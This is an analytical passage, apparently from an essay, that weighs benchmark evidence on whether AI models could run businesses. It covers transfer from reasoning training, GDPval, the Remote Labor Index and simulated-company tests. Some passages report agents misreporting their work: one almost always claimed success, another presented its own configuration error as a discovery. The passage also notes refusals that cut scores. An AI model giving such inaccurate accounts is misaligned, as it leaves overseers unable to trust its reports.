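One version learned by imitation. A larger model wrote solutions, the researchers kept those that reached the right answer, and the smaller model learned to reproduce them word for word. The other version learned by reinforcement, writing its own solutions and getting a reward when the final answer was correct. The scores below are percentages.

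| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Health-care exam questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
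| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Spotting invented claims | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both versions improved greatly at mathematics, but only the gains from reinforcement carried over well to other tasks. Reinforcement raised the programming score by 10.9 points, although the model had not practised programming. Imitation lowered that score by 7.8 points and sharply lowered scores on the last four tests, none of which needs much reasoning.

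Huan and colleagues traced the difference to how much each method changed the model. They asked both versions to write an email resigning from a job. The reinforced model chose a word that the original model would have ranked differently at only 14 places, compared with 158 for the imitating model. The imitating model had copied its teacher's style along with the mathematics, and many of its additions were words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which suit a long calculation but are no use in a resignation email.

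The benefits of reinforcement are smaller than the averages suggest. The reinforced model improved by far the most in planning, from 10.7% to 65.4%, but the imitating model improved just as much there. The original model had never learned to answer questions properly, so both versions may only have learned to give answers in the expected form. The reinforced model's average gain on the four reasoning tests is 20.8 points, but it falls to about 9.5 without planning. Very little carried over to health-care questions and following instructions, where the gains were 2.6 and 0.8 points.

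The planning test also distorts the index that Huan and colleagues use to summarise transfer, which divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. A second imitating model, which copied shorter solutions, scored 741.5 on this index for other kinds of reasoning, compared with 79.6 for the reinforced model, even though it barely improved at mathematics and got worse at programming. Its score was high because dividing by a small gain in mathematics gives a large ratio, and because a rise from 10.7% to 69.3% in planning counts as a relative gain of nearly 550%.

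Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 models that other developers had trained to reason. Most of those that excelled at mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other subjects, though models trained by reinforcement did better than those trained by imitation. These models differ in many other ways, so the experiment with a single starting model is better evidence. That experiment shows that practice at one checkable skill can improve another. It did not test tasks where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as deciding whom to hire.

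### Training on office work

Mercor (2026), a company that sells training data to AI developers, trained a model on the kinds of tasks professionals do with software, then tried it on other tests. One test consists of jobs that each involve several of 32 applications and take about 20 operations. Mercor's model completed 34.6% of these jobs, compared with 26.5% for GLM-4.7. On written problems from consulting, banking, law and medicine, which required no software, its score rose from 52.5% to 58.2%.

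These are gains of 8 and 6 points, and both the training and the tests concerned professional work. The results are encouraging for anyone who wants to train a model directly for office work, but they don't show that training on programming would have produced the same gains. The figures also come from Mercor, which has an obvious interest in showing that this kind of training is worth buying.

Epoch's August article gives some evidence that models' skills can carry over to tasks less like those they practised. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch hasn't named, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. They also rebuild software nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. But when Epoch had models play a long strategic board game repeatedly, they showed little or no sign of learning from experience, whereas a new manager who repeatedly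 replayed the same season would be expected to improve.

### Gaps that close quickly

A critic of the deep view can always point to something that current models do badly. ARC-AGI, a series of tests designed to resist preparation, shows how long such gaps last. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the original version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to keep only the largest shape.

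ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the original ARC-AGI benchmark, seemed clearly beyond AI models in May 2025, when leading models scored 3.0%. By July 2026 the figure was 92.5%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released this version in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported a score of 62.7% that September, using its standard harness.

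The rapid rise is a reason not to assume that a current weakness is permanent. But the near-zero starting score also shows the risk of inferring general ability from one test. According to the foundation's figures, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the original ARC-AGI and 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. If the first score had reflected a general ability to learn from a few examples, the second should have been far higher.

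Targeted work probably closed some of the gap. The puzzles have definite answers, which suits reinforcement learning, and a developer can produce thousands of similar ones. The foundation keeps its test puzzles private, which prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on similar puzzles, as happened with Winograd schemas. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) lists methods that people have used on the original puzzles, including specialised neural networks and brute-force search as well as language models.

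The software around the model, called the harness, also affects its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what stays in the model's context during a long game. The model was the same both times, so the extra 37 points can't reflect growth in its general ability.

Still, broad ability must have contributed. Brute-force search could never have learned an unfamiliar game and also written a legal summary, and GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model. Epoch's unnamed game is further evidence, because nobody is likely to have trained a model on it. Outsiders can't tell from the scores how much broad ability contributed, because they don't know what was in the models' training data.

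In judging whether AI could run a company, why the gap closed matters more than how fast it closed. If broad ability closed it, we should expect gaps in management to close too, without special effort. But if practice closed it, a developer would need thousands of scored attempts at management, which a real company can't provide.

### Uneven ability across domains

Another way to compare subjects is by a model's time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates. The time horizon is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the horizon for software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

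Other subjects show similar growth from very different starting points. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes exponential trends in several of them and predicts that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will span several orders of magnitude. If two subjects differed a hundredfold, a model that could do two-hour programming tasks could do only 72-second tasks in its weaker subject.

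With a hundredfold difference, the weak subject would need about 6.6 doublings to reach the strong one's present level. That would take almost four years at one doubling every seven months, or a little over two years at one every four months. By then the strong subject would have improved by the same factor, so two subjects can grow in parallel while a large gap between them persists. We also can't tell from parallel growth, or from the correlations between benchmarks, whether a single ability is driving both subjects.

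Individual measurements are rough. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is about 11 times the lower, so small differences between models mean little, but an error of that size cannot explain a hundredfold difference between subjects. METR's tasks have since become too easy for the best models, and METR now treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

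The growth may also be slower where results are hard to check. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up around 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason, but most of those measures concern programming and mathematics. Much of a manager's work has no clear right answer, and Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks of that kind may not have sped up in the same way.

Even within software, a long horizon doesn't make a model equivalent to an experienced employee. METR compares models with people who have the relevant skills but little background on the job, such as new hires or remote contractors. A model with an eight-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that such a person could pick up and finish in eight hours. It may still lack the kind of unwritten knowledge that the dental company's manager has.

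## Tests on paid work outside programming

General intelligence as defined here includes doing what accountants, lawyers and video editors do, so the most direct way to test for it is to give models samples of that work. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, matched or beat professionals 85% of the time on one such test and 6% of the time on another.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. The researchers chose 44 occupations, taking those with the largest total wages in each sector, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. Nursing is among them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), but a test of digital work can cover only a nurse's digital tasks, such as writing care plans.

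Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and an expert's finished product. The average task takes an expert seven hours. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one that asks for a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The request specifies what each of the five musicians needs, where the drummer's loudspeaker goes (at about ten o'clock) and in which direction to number the speakers. A technician would probably have had to ask the band for much of this.

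Other experts from the same occupation scored the models by comparing unlabelled deliverables for 220 of the tasks. Each comparison took over an hour on average. A model succeeds if the expert prefers its work to the professional's or rates them equal. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded 47.6% of the time. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro*.

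Ties count as successes, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score more than 50%. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that GPT-5.2 Pro, the leader in February 2026, won 60% of comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%, for a score of 74%. With the same share of ties, a model equal to the professionals would have scored 57%. On these tasks, the graders therefore preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the experts' by a wide margin.

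The expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and their preferences may depend partly on appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons when the deliverable was plain text, but 46% for PDFs and 48% for slides. The Decoder plausibly suggests that neat layout swayed the graders. The plain-text tasks may also have suited the model less, because they tend to come from different occupations, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out.

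In the same April results, Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 on a test of real-world coding, 64.3% to 58.6%, but lost on the office work in GDPval, 80.3% to 84.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came third on both. Results from three models prove little, but these are consistent with a strong but imperfect correlation between coding and office skills.

### The Remote Labor Index

For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought work that freelancers had already done (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and removed those they couldn't test fairly. They then paid freelancers an average of $41 for each old project, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. After several rounds of checking, they had 240 projects in 23 categories,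 such as animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. The average project had taken 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half had taken 11.5 hours or less.

An agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver the whole project. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if they judge that its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. When the test was released in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

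Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. Because almost all RLI projects failed, this is weak evidence that the evaluators could recognise the few successes. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time.

The work was poor in 46% of the failures and incomplete in 36%, for example because a video stopped early. About 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Most of the early successes involved making sound effects, logos and advertisements, writing reports, or retrieving data.

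The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates for three newer models: 15.8% of projects for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. One project was to redesign an engagement ring for a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and a client wouldn't have accepted it.

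For another project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. It delivered a malformed model and a good-looking picture that it had made separately with an image generator. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this. When the researchers used an AI agent as the evaluator, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. They attribute the gap to the agent's weakness at operating professional software. Still, having a second agent criticise drafts improved the deliverables, so an imperfect checker can be useful.

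### Why one model can score 85% and 6%

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare the model's work with a professional's, so their scoring rules are more similar than their scores would lead one to expect. Graders for the Remote Labor Index also judge whether a client would accept the work, so a deliverable that looks good can fail because of one serious fault. A GDPval grader might prefer a well-presented report with a wrong figure to a plainer report without the error, especially if the grader missed it.

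Errors also compound over a whole project, as they did in the 400-sentence contract. If a project has 17 necessary parts and a model has an independent 85% chance of getting each one right, the model will complete the project only about 6% of the time (0.85^17).

But this can't be the main explanation if longer projects have more parts, because the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that took people longer, and if anything slightly better. Models still couldn't do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. This also means that METR's time horizons, which rank tasks by how long people need for them, don't apply to freelance work in general.

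The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, delivered as documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual or audio work, because evaluators had to be able to inspect the results in a web browser. Brand and Burnham note that models are generally weaker at such work than at text. If this explanation is right, GPT-5.5's two scores measure different abilities, and neither measures its ability at paid work as a whole. The gap counts against the argument from AI-completeness whether or not this explanation is right. If the GDPval tasks required general intelligence, a model that did them better than professionals should also have been able to animate an advertisement.

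### A coding agent in business software

Neither test focuses on the step from programming to management. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, tested part of that step by giving a coding agent a fictional company's records in Odoo, a single program for managing sales, stock, purchasing and staff. The agent had to do everything by writing and running code.

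In one task, a customer needs 40 office chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and another customer needs 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The company must keep a gross margin of at least 25% and spend as little as possible on supplies. Both budgets come to $300 a chair, so each chair can cost the company no more than $225. The agent must check the stock, decide what to build or buy, and enter the orders. A separate program then checks whether the final database is correct.

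An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios, such as choosing the cheapest vendor or issuing an invoice, even though it had almost no documentation and had to work out how Odoo stores its data. As the researchers added decisions and constraints, its plans first became needlessly expensive, though still workable, and then broke the constraints.

Some failures occurred between the business problem and the code. In one scenario, company policy allowed orders only from American vendors:

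1. The agent read the policy and correctly concluded that it had to filter the list of vendors.
2. The database recorded each vendor's country, so the filter needed only to look there.
3. The agent instead wrote code that checked whether the vendor's name contained a word such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst".
4. Nothing in Odoo flags a purchase that breaks company policy, so the agent had no sign of a mistake.

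This filter would count a Canadian firm called Northern Timber as American, but not an Ohio firm called Hudson Parts. Someone would have to compare the code with the agent's plan to notice the mistake, because a programmer who saw only the code might find nothing wrong with it and a manager who saw only the plan would approve.

In another scenario the code was sound but the agent misunderstood the situation. It had to write off some circuit boards that were damaged by condensation and stored in the warehouse with everything else. The agent assumed that damp boards must be in a fridge, searched the records for a location called "fridge", found none and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away.

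The agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that training on code causes this overconfidence. A program that fails usually produces an error message, so a model may learn to assume that code works if it runs. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, some of what a model learns from programming harms its work in business. In their argument, the advocates consider only the transfer of useful habits.

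The study used only 20 scenarios and two models from 2025, and it had no human employees for comparison. The researchers say the harder allocation problems would be difficult for people to solve without a computer. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested newer models on similar work that July, using 657 tasks in simulated versions of 40 business applications, including email, spreadsheets and sales records. The best model, Fable 5, completed 48.6% of the objectives without breaking a rule.

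### Offices, archives and real colleagues' standards

In *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), an agent may have to ask a coworker for information before it can finish a task, which GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't test. Agents work in a simulated software company, where they browse internal websites, write code and message coworkers. Language models play the coworkers (*TheMCPCompany*, 2025), and agents get partial credit for reaching intermediate checkpoints. The best agent completed 30% of the tasks on its own, but that result is too old to be strong evidence about current models.

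In GDPx, a test the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, models have to search for the information they need. One finance task, described in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, involves a fund buying about 62% of a snack company, and the model has to find the relevant facts among some 2,000 files. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 12% of the tasks across eleven fields, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). Every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance.

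One reason for caution about these low scores is that the companies that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI developers, so they benefit from showing that models have a lot to learn. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra would have come first.

A strict pass mark can also hide a lot of partly good work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every task or sent it back for revision. Counting only tasks accepted without revision would therefore give a score of 0%.

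In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit that was too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Among its errors, this one is especially relevant to management, because a manager could similarly cut the advertising budget and then report that customers have lost interest. In general, the models tested did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that depended on judgement.

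### What the tests leave out

Tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index begin after someone has decided what to do. A GDPval task might be to prepare a budget for a dental software company, but not to notice that the company is running out of money. Patwardhan and colleagues say that finding the context and working out what to do often take effort in real jobs, and found that models did worse when the request gave less context.

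The model also works alone, without a client who can say which of two designs she prefers or change her mind after seeing a draft. GDPval excludes tasks that need communication between people or extensive unwritten knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index excludes customer service and tutoring. Brand and Burnham note that the tasks also come without a company's wider policies and strategy, which an employee would have to keep in mind.

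Work whose value appears only later is also missing. Mazeika and colleagues left out search engine optimisation (changing a website so that it ranks higher in search results) because evaluators would have had to wait to see whether it had worked. This rule is sensible for a test, but it would also exclude most of a chief executive's important decisions. Neither test covers work that can't be sent as a file, such as calming an angry supplier or inspecting a building.

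The Remote Labor Index also omits back-end development, the programming behind a website that users don't see, because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a browser. Models are good at programming, so this exclusion, unlike some of the others, may cause the test to understate how well they would do on all of Upwork's digital work.

### How quickly scores have risen

As on ARC-AGI, scores on these tests have risen quickly. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored only 13.7% on GDPval, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. The best scores since then are:

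| Date | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | 74% | 4.2% |
| March 2026 | 83.0% | – |
| April 2026 | 84.9% | – |
| July 2026 | – | 15.8% |

The March figure is for GPT-5.4 and comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*. Import AI (2026) dates the rise on the Remote Labor Index to the nine months from October to July and gives the last score as 16.1%, slightly above the one now listed. Over those months the score grew 6.3-fold. If it grew 6.3-fold again in the next nine, it would reach 100% in April 2027. Growth has to slow as the score nears 100%, and the remaining projects are probably harder, so this is not a forecast, but it shows that a score of 2.5% was a poor predictor of results over the following year.

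Better testing conditions account for some of the rise. The first agents had one hour and a budget of $30 per project, while the July models had up to 24 hours, at least $50, more than 30 professional programs and an agent to criticise their drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had much more time and software than the first agents, and it scored only about 4%. The scores of the three models tested in July also differed widely under similar conditions, although Fable 5 had a larger budget than the others. Much of the increase must therefore come from improvements in the models.

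GDPval is now too easy to separate the best models from professionals, and OpenAI has made an internal successor with longer assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on the new test. Patwardhan and colleagues had listed the missing context and interaction as limitations in the original GDPval paper, when the best model was still losing to the professionals, so the change of test doesn't redefine success after the fact, as in the AI effect.

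So far, models have taken over paid work one task at a time. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates this work. When they asked the same model to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, it included so much information that the graphic was hard to read.

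## Simulated companies

The tests on paid work begin after someone has decided what to do. In a simulated company, the model has to make those decisions itself over months of simulated time, and an early mistake can use up money it needs later. This comes closer to testing whether a good programmer can run a company, although the customers' behavior is calculated from equations.

### CEO-Bench

In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), the most detailed of these tests, an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days. The company sells subscriptions and starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent's score is the company's cash at the end. If the balance ever falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the simulation stops.

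The agent has 34 tools, with which it can set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add server capacity, pay for customer support and negotiate with large customers. It can also query a database of 19 tables, with data such as orders, payments and support requests. It does all this by writing Python programs, so the test suits coding agents very well. Code controls everything in this company, so the advocates' premise about reach holds here.

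The agent can't see how satisfied customers are, how much they would pay or what quality they would put up with. It has to infer these things from cancellations, support requests and posts on a simulated social network. Customers fall into 26 groups, some of which the agent discovers only by paying for market research. Meanwhile, rivals improve their products, tastes change and the economy goes through booms and slumps.

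Two other tests have the same or almost the same name. Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) also call their test CEO-Bench in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, but it examines how a model reallocates a company's resources when its specialist advisers disagree. Weichsel (2026) announced a set of financial and operational tasks in *Introducing CEO Bench*, based on the files of a fictional mattress-and-sleep brand. All the CEO-Bench results below are for the Princeton test by Chen and colleagues.

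### A price rise, step by step

Suppose the company has 3,000 customers on a $25 monthly plan and the agent raises the price to $30. The figures are invented, but the steps follow the simulator's rules.

1. Every customer has a budget and a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price. The price rise therefore makes customers more demanding without making the product any better.
2. Customers pay every 30 days, on different dates, so about 100 of them meet the new price each day. A customer renews if some plan is within budget and good enough for its price, and otherwise cancels. If 10% cancel, the company collects 2,700 × $30 = $81,000 in the first month, compared with $75,000 at the old price.
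3. The customers who stay are less satisfied. They make more support requests and complain more in public, and the company's reputation suffers. The number of new customers is proportional to reputation, so if reputation falls by 10%, the same advertising brings in 10% fewer people.
4. In the second month a rival launches a better product, which raises everyone's expectations. At $25, only 5% of customers would have left. At $30, many more were close to their limit, and 25% leave. The company collects 2,025 × $30 = $60,750, compared with $71,250 at the old price.

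The price rise had brought in an extra $6,000 after one month, but after two months the company was $4,500 worse off, even without counting the new customers it failed to attract.

Satisfaction also changes slowly, because the simulator averages each day's experience with the past:

satisfaction today = λ × satisfaction yesterday + (1 − λ) × today's surplus

The surplus is the quality a customer experiences minus the quality that customer expects for the price. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the surplus drops from 10 to −5 overnight. Satisfaction is still 8.5 on the first day and doesn't fall below zero until the eleventh, and the resulting complaints come even later.

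An agent that looks at its accounts after a month will conclude that the price rise worked. When customers leave in the second month, it may blame the rival, or the economy, since it gets economic figures only after a delay. Some customers also leave at random. Like the manager with last spring's prices, the agent can't rerun the same two months at $25.

### Final balances

Chen and colleagues ran each model three times and later revised their results. The revised table gives the final balance only for each model's best run.

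| Model | Bankrupt runs out of 3 | Final cash in best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12,630,078 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11,313,982 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2,399,209 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,346 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,126 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | $70,620 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | $64,459 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | $59,625 |
| GLM 5.2 | 2 | $54,327 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | $43,598 |
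| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | $38,166 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,260 |
| GLM 5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | 3 each | Bankrupt |
| Rule-based program | – | $15,756,408 |

Only three models finished above the starting $1 million, even in their best runs, and all three finished below a simple program that follows fixed rules. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Three other models were the only ones that never went bankrupt, but they lost between 63% and 96% of the company's money in their best runs.

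Success was also unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol made over $10 million once and went bankrupt around day 190 the other two times. Average survival times imply that Fable 5's failed run lasted until day 385 and Opus 4.8's until day 134. Three runs are too few to measure such risks well, since a model that goes bankrupt half the time would still survive all three runs one time in eight.

The first results, from June 2026, were very different. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* gives $47.15 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5, all above the rule-based program's balance. In the revised results, GPT-5.5's best run ends with about $33,000. The revision doesn't explain the change. The program's balance is the same in both versions, so the researchers may have changed how the agents work rather than how the market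 works, but that is a guess. In the June results, Chen and colleagues also noted that one Fable 5 run had stopped because the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 had handled some of the requests in the other two runs.

Every model did worse than fixed rules only in the revised results, but in both versions models often went bankrupt and their outcomes varied enormously from run to run.

### The program that beat the models

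The rule-based program prices its three plans at $12, $25 and $55 and never changes them. It sells to a single group of customers. Every day it spends $6,000 improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 advertising to them. It stops this spending if cash falls to $100,000. Each week it adjusts server capacity to recent use. It does no market research, offers no discounts, ignores social media and never negotiates.

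Losing to this program is less embarrassing than it sounds, because it had two large advantages. The researchers tried 24 versions of it, with different prices, target groups, spending levels and cash limits, and reported the best. They also tested these versions with the same random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's chance events) as in the models' runs, whereas an agent had to choose its strategy without knowing how the 500 days would turn out.

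The program also looked up in the simulator's own table which of several advertising channels works best for each group of customers. An agent has to find this out by spending money on advertising and studying the results.

Its $15.76 million is therefore better evidence of what simple rules can earn with hindsight than of what a simple-minded manager would earn. We would learn more from the average result of the 24 versions, or from the best version's result in a market with a different seed, but the researchers report neither.

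They report no results for people either, which is a bigger gap, so we don't know whether an experienced manager would have made $100 million in this simulation or gone bankrupt in the second month. The researchers estimate that about $2.2 billion was achievable, but they assume the company starts every kind of research project on the first day. Those projects cost $9.2 million in total, and the company has only $1 million. The researchers call the figure approximate and say it ignores cash-flow limits.

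### Good forecasts and bad management

The best agents wrote impressive code. On day 231 of its best run, Opus 4.8 wrote the kind of program a human analyst might well write. It grouped customers by plan and by when they had joined, calculated the share of each group that had just cancelled, and used these shares to predict the next week's income.

According to the program's output, about 16,000 customers had come up for renewal that week, and only 2,337 had stayed. The largest group was 10,613 fairly recent customers on the cheapest plan, and all of them had left. The agent measured its losses precisely, but only after it had paid to attract thousands of people who didn't want to stay. Some of the losses may have been deliberate, because by then the agent had turned from growth to collecting what cash it could. By the middle of the simulation, it had no customers.

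Fable 5 wrote a similar program on day 469 to forecast the company's cash in the final weeks under several assumptions about cancellations. Its central forecast was $12.60 million, and the company finished with $12.63 million. The company already had $12.59 million, so a forecast of no change would have been almost as accurate.

These cases count against the decomposition premise, the claim that running a company consists of tasks that a coding agent can already do. The agents did well at tasks of that kind, such as querying a database, estimating cancellation rates and projecting cash, but much less well at deciding which customers to pursue, how fast to grow and when to stop spending. A model can produce excellent analyses and still bankrupt its company if they address the wrong question or come too late.

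Still, analysis and success were somewhat related. In the first four weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 forecast their cash much more accurately than three of the models that went bankrupt in every run, and they put more of their advertising into the best channel. Fable 5 also spent 88% of its development budget on improvements for particular groups of customers, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20. In this market, such improvements are harder for rivals to copy. The two stronger models also used the word "if" more often in their notes, which the researchers took as a sign of planning. This is weak evidence, since a model can write "if" without making a useful plan.

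This pattern fits the modest version of the inference, in which skill at analysis only makes success at management more likely.

### A startup with dishonest clients

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a different difficulty, working out whom to trust. The agent runs a startup for a year with $200,000 and a fixed staff. It earns money by accepting contracts and assigning employees to them. Employees become faster with practice, but every completed contract raises their wages.

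About a third of the contracts on offer come from dishonest clients. After the agent accepts one, the amount of work grows until the deadline is nearly impossible to meet. An agent that misses the deadline pays a penalty of 35% of the advertised fee, so a failed $20,000 contract costs $7,000 as well as weeks of wages. The dishonest clients offer attractive fees and the simulation doesn't label them, so the agent can identify them only by noticing whose contracts keep failing.

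Each contract completed for an honest client builds trust, which can cut the work on later contracts with that client by up to half. An agent that stays with one or two good clients can therefore complete more contracts a month, which builds more trust. An agent that spreads its work across many clients misses this benefit while its wage bill keeps rising.

Five of the 12 models made a profit on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging $1.27 million, followed by GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with over $1 million. Half of the models accepted contracts from dishonest clients more often than if they had chosen at random, presumably because of the fees. He and colleagues attribute 47% of the bankruptcies to these clients.

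Some of these apparent failures of judgement are due to the way the test limits memory. An agent in YC-Bench sees only its last 20 turns and a notepad that it can write on at any time. If it doesn't write down that a client cheated it, it soon loses that information, which a human manager wouldn't forget so quickly. Use of the notepad was the strongest predictor of success, and in two-thirds of the runs the agent never noted a client to avoid. But the agents could have kept a list of bad clients, and deciding what to write down is part of a manager's job.

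### A coffee market with six firms

In CEO-Bench and YC-Bench, formulas determine how customers and rivals behave. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the formulas with other agents. Two farmers, two roasters and two retailers trade with each other for 90 simulated days, and a coding agent runs each firm. Only the shoppers who buy from the retailers follow a formula. The model under test runs one roaster, which starts with $7,000, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms.

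The roaster has to buy green beans, roast them and sell them before they go stale after 21 days. It negotiates through offers and messages. One of the farms is cheaper but often delivers late or sends less than ordered, and the agent has to learn this from experience.

| Model running the roaster | Average net income over three runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 |
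| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 |
| Rule-based program | $3,163 |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 |

Here the best model earned five times as much as a rule-based program, the reverse of the revised CEO-Bench result. The comparison is fairer because this program used only information that the agents could see. The models in the middle of the table are harder to rank because the program's income varied from run to run by more than its average. It isn't clear that Kimi K3.1 Pro was better than the program or that GLM-5.3 was worse.

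The results of the two leading models support the idea that programming helps with management. GPT-6 Astra wrote a trading script that accepted offers above a minimum price, paid bills when they were due and listed the remaining stock for sale. It issued more than half of its business commands through this script. Sonnet 5.5 also wrote scripts, to combine commands and tidy their output. When Sugiura and colleagues set the models to reason less, both stopped writing scripts and earned much less. We can't tell how much of the drop in earnings came from the lack of scripts, since less reasoning would also lead to worse decisions.

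However, another source of Sonnet 5.5's lead was skilful bargaining, which has little to do with code. The model offered farmers 15% less than their asking price on average, while the other models offered 2% to 9% less. Farmers rejected more of its offers, but they also lowered their prices, and Sonnet ended up paying about $4 a kilogram instead of $5 to $7. As Sugiura and colleagues point out, this bargaining mostly moved money from the farms to the roaster and created little new value.

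### Circular trades

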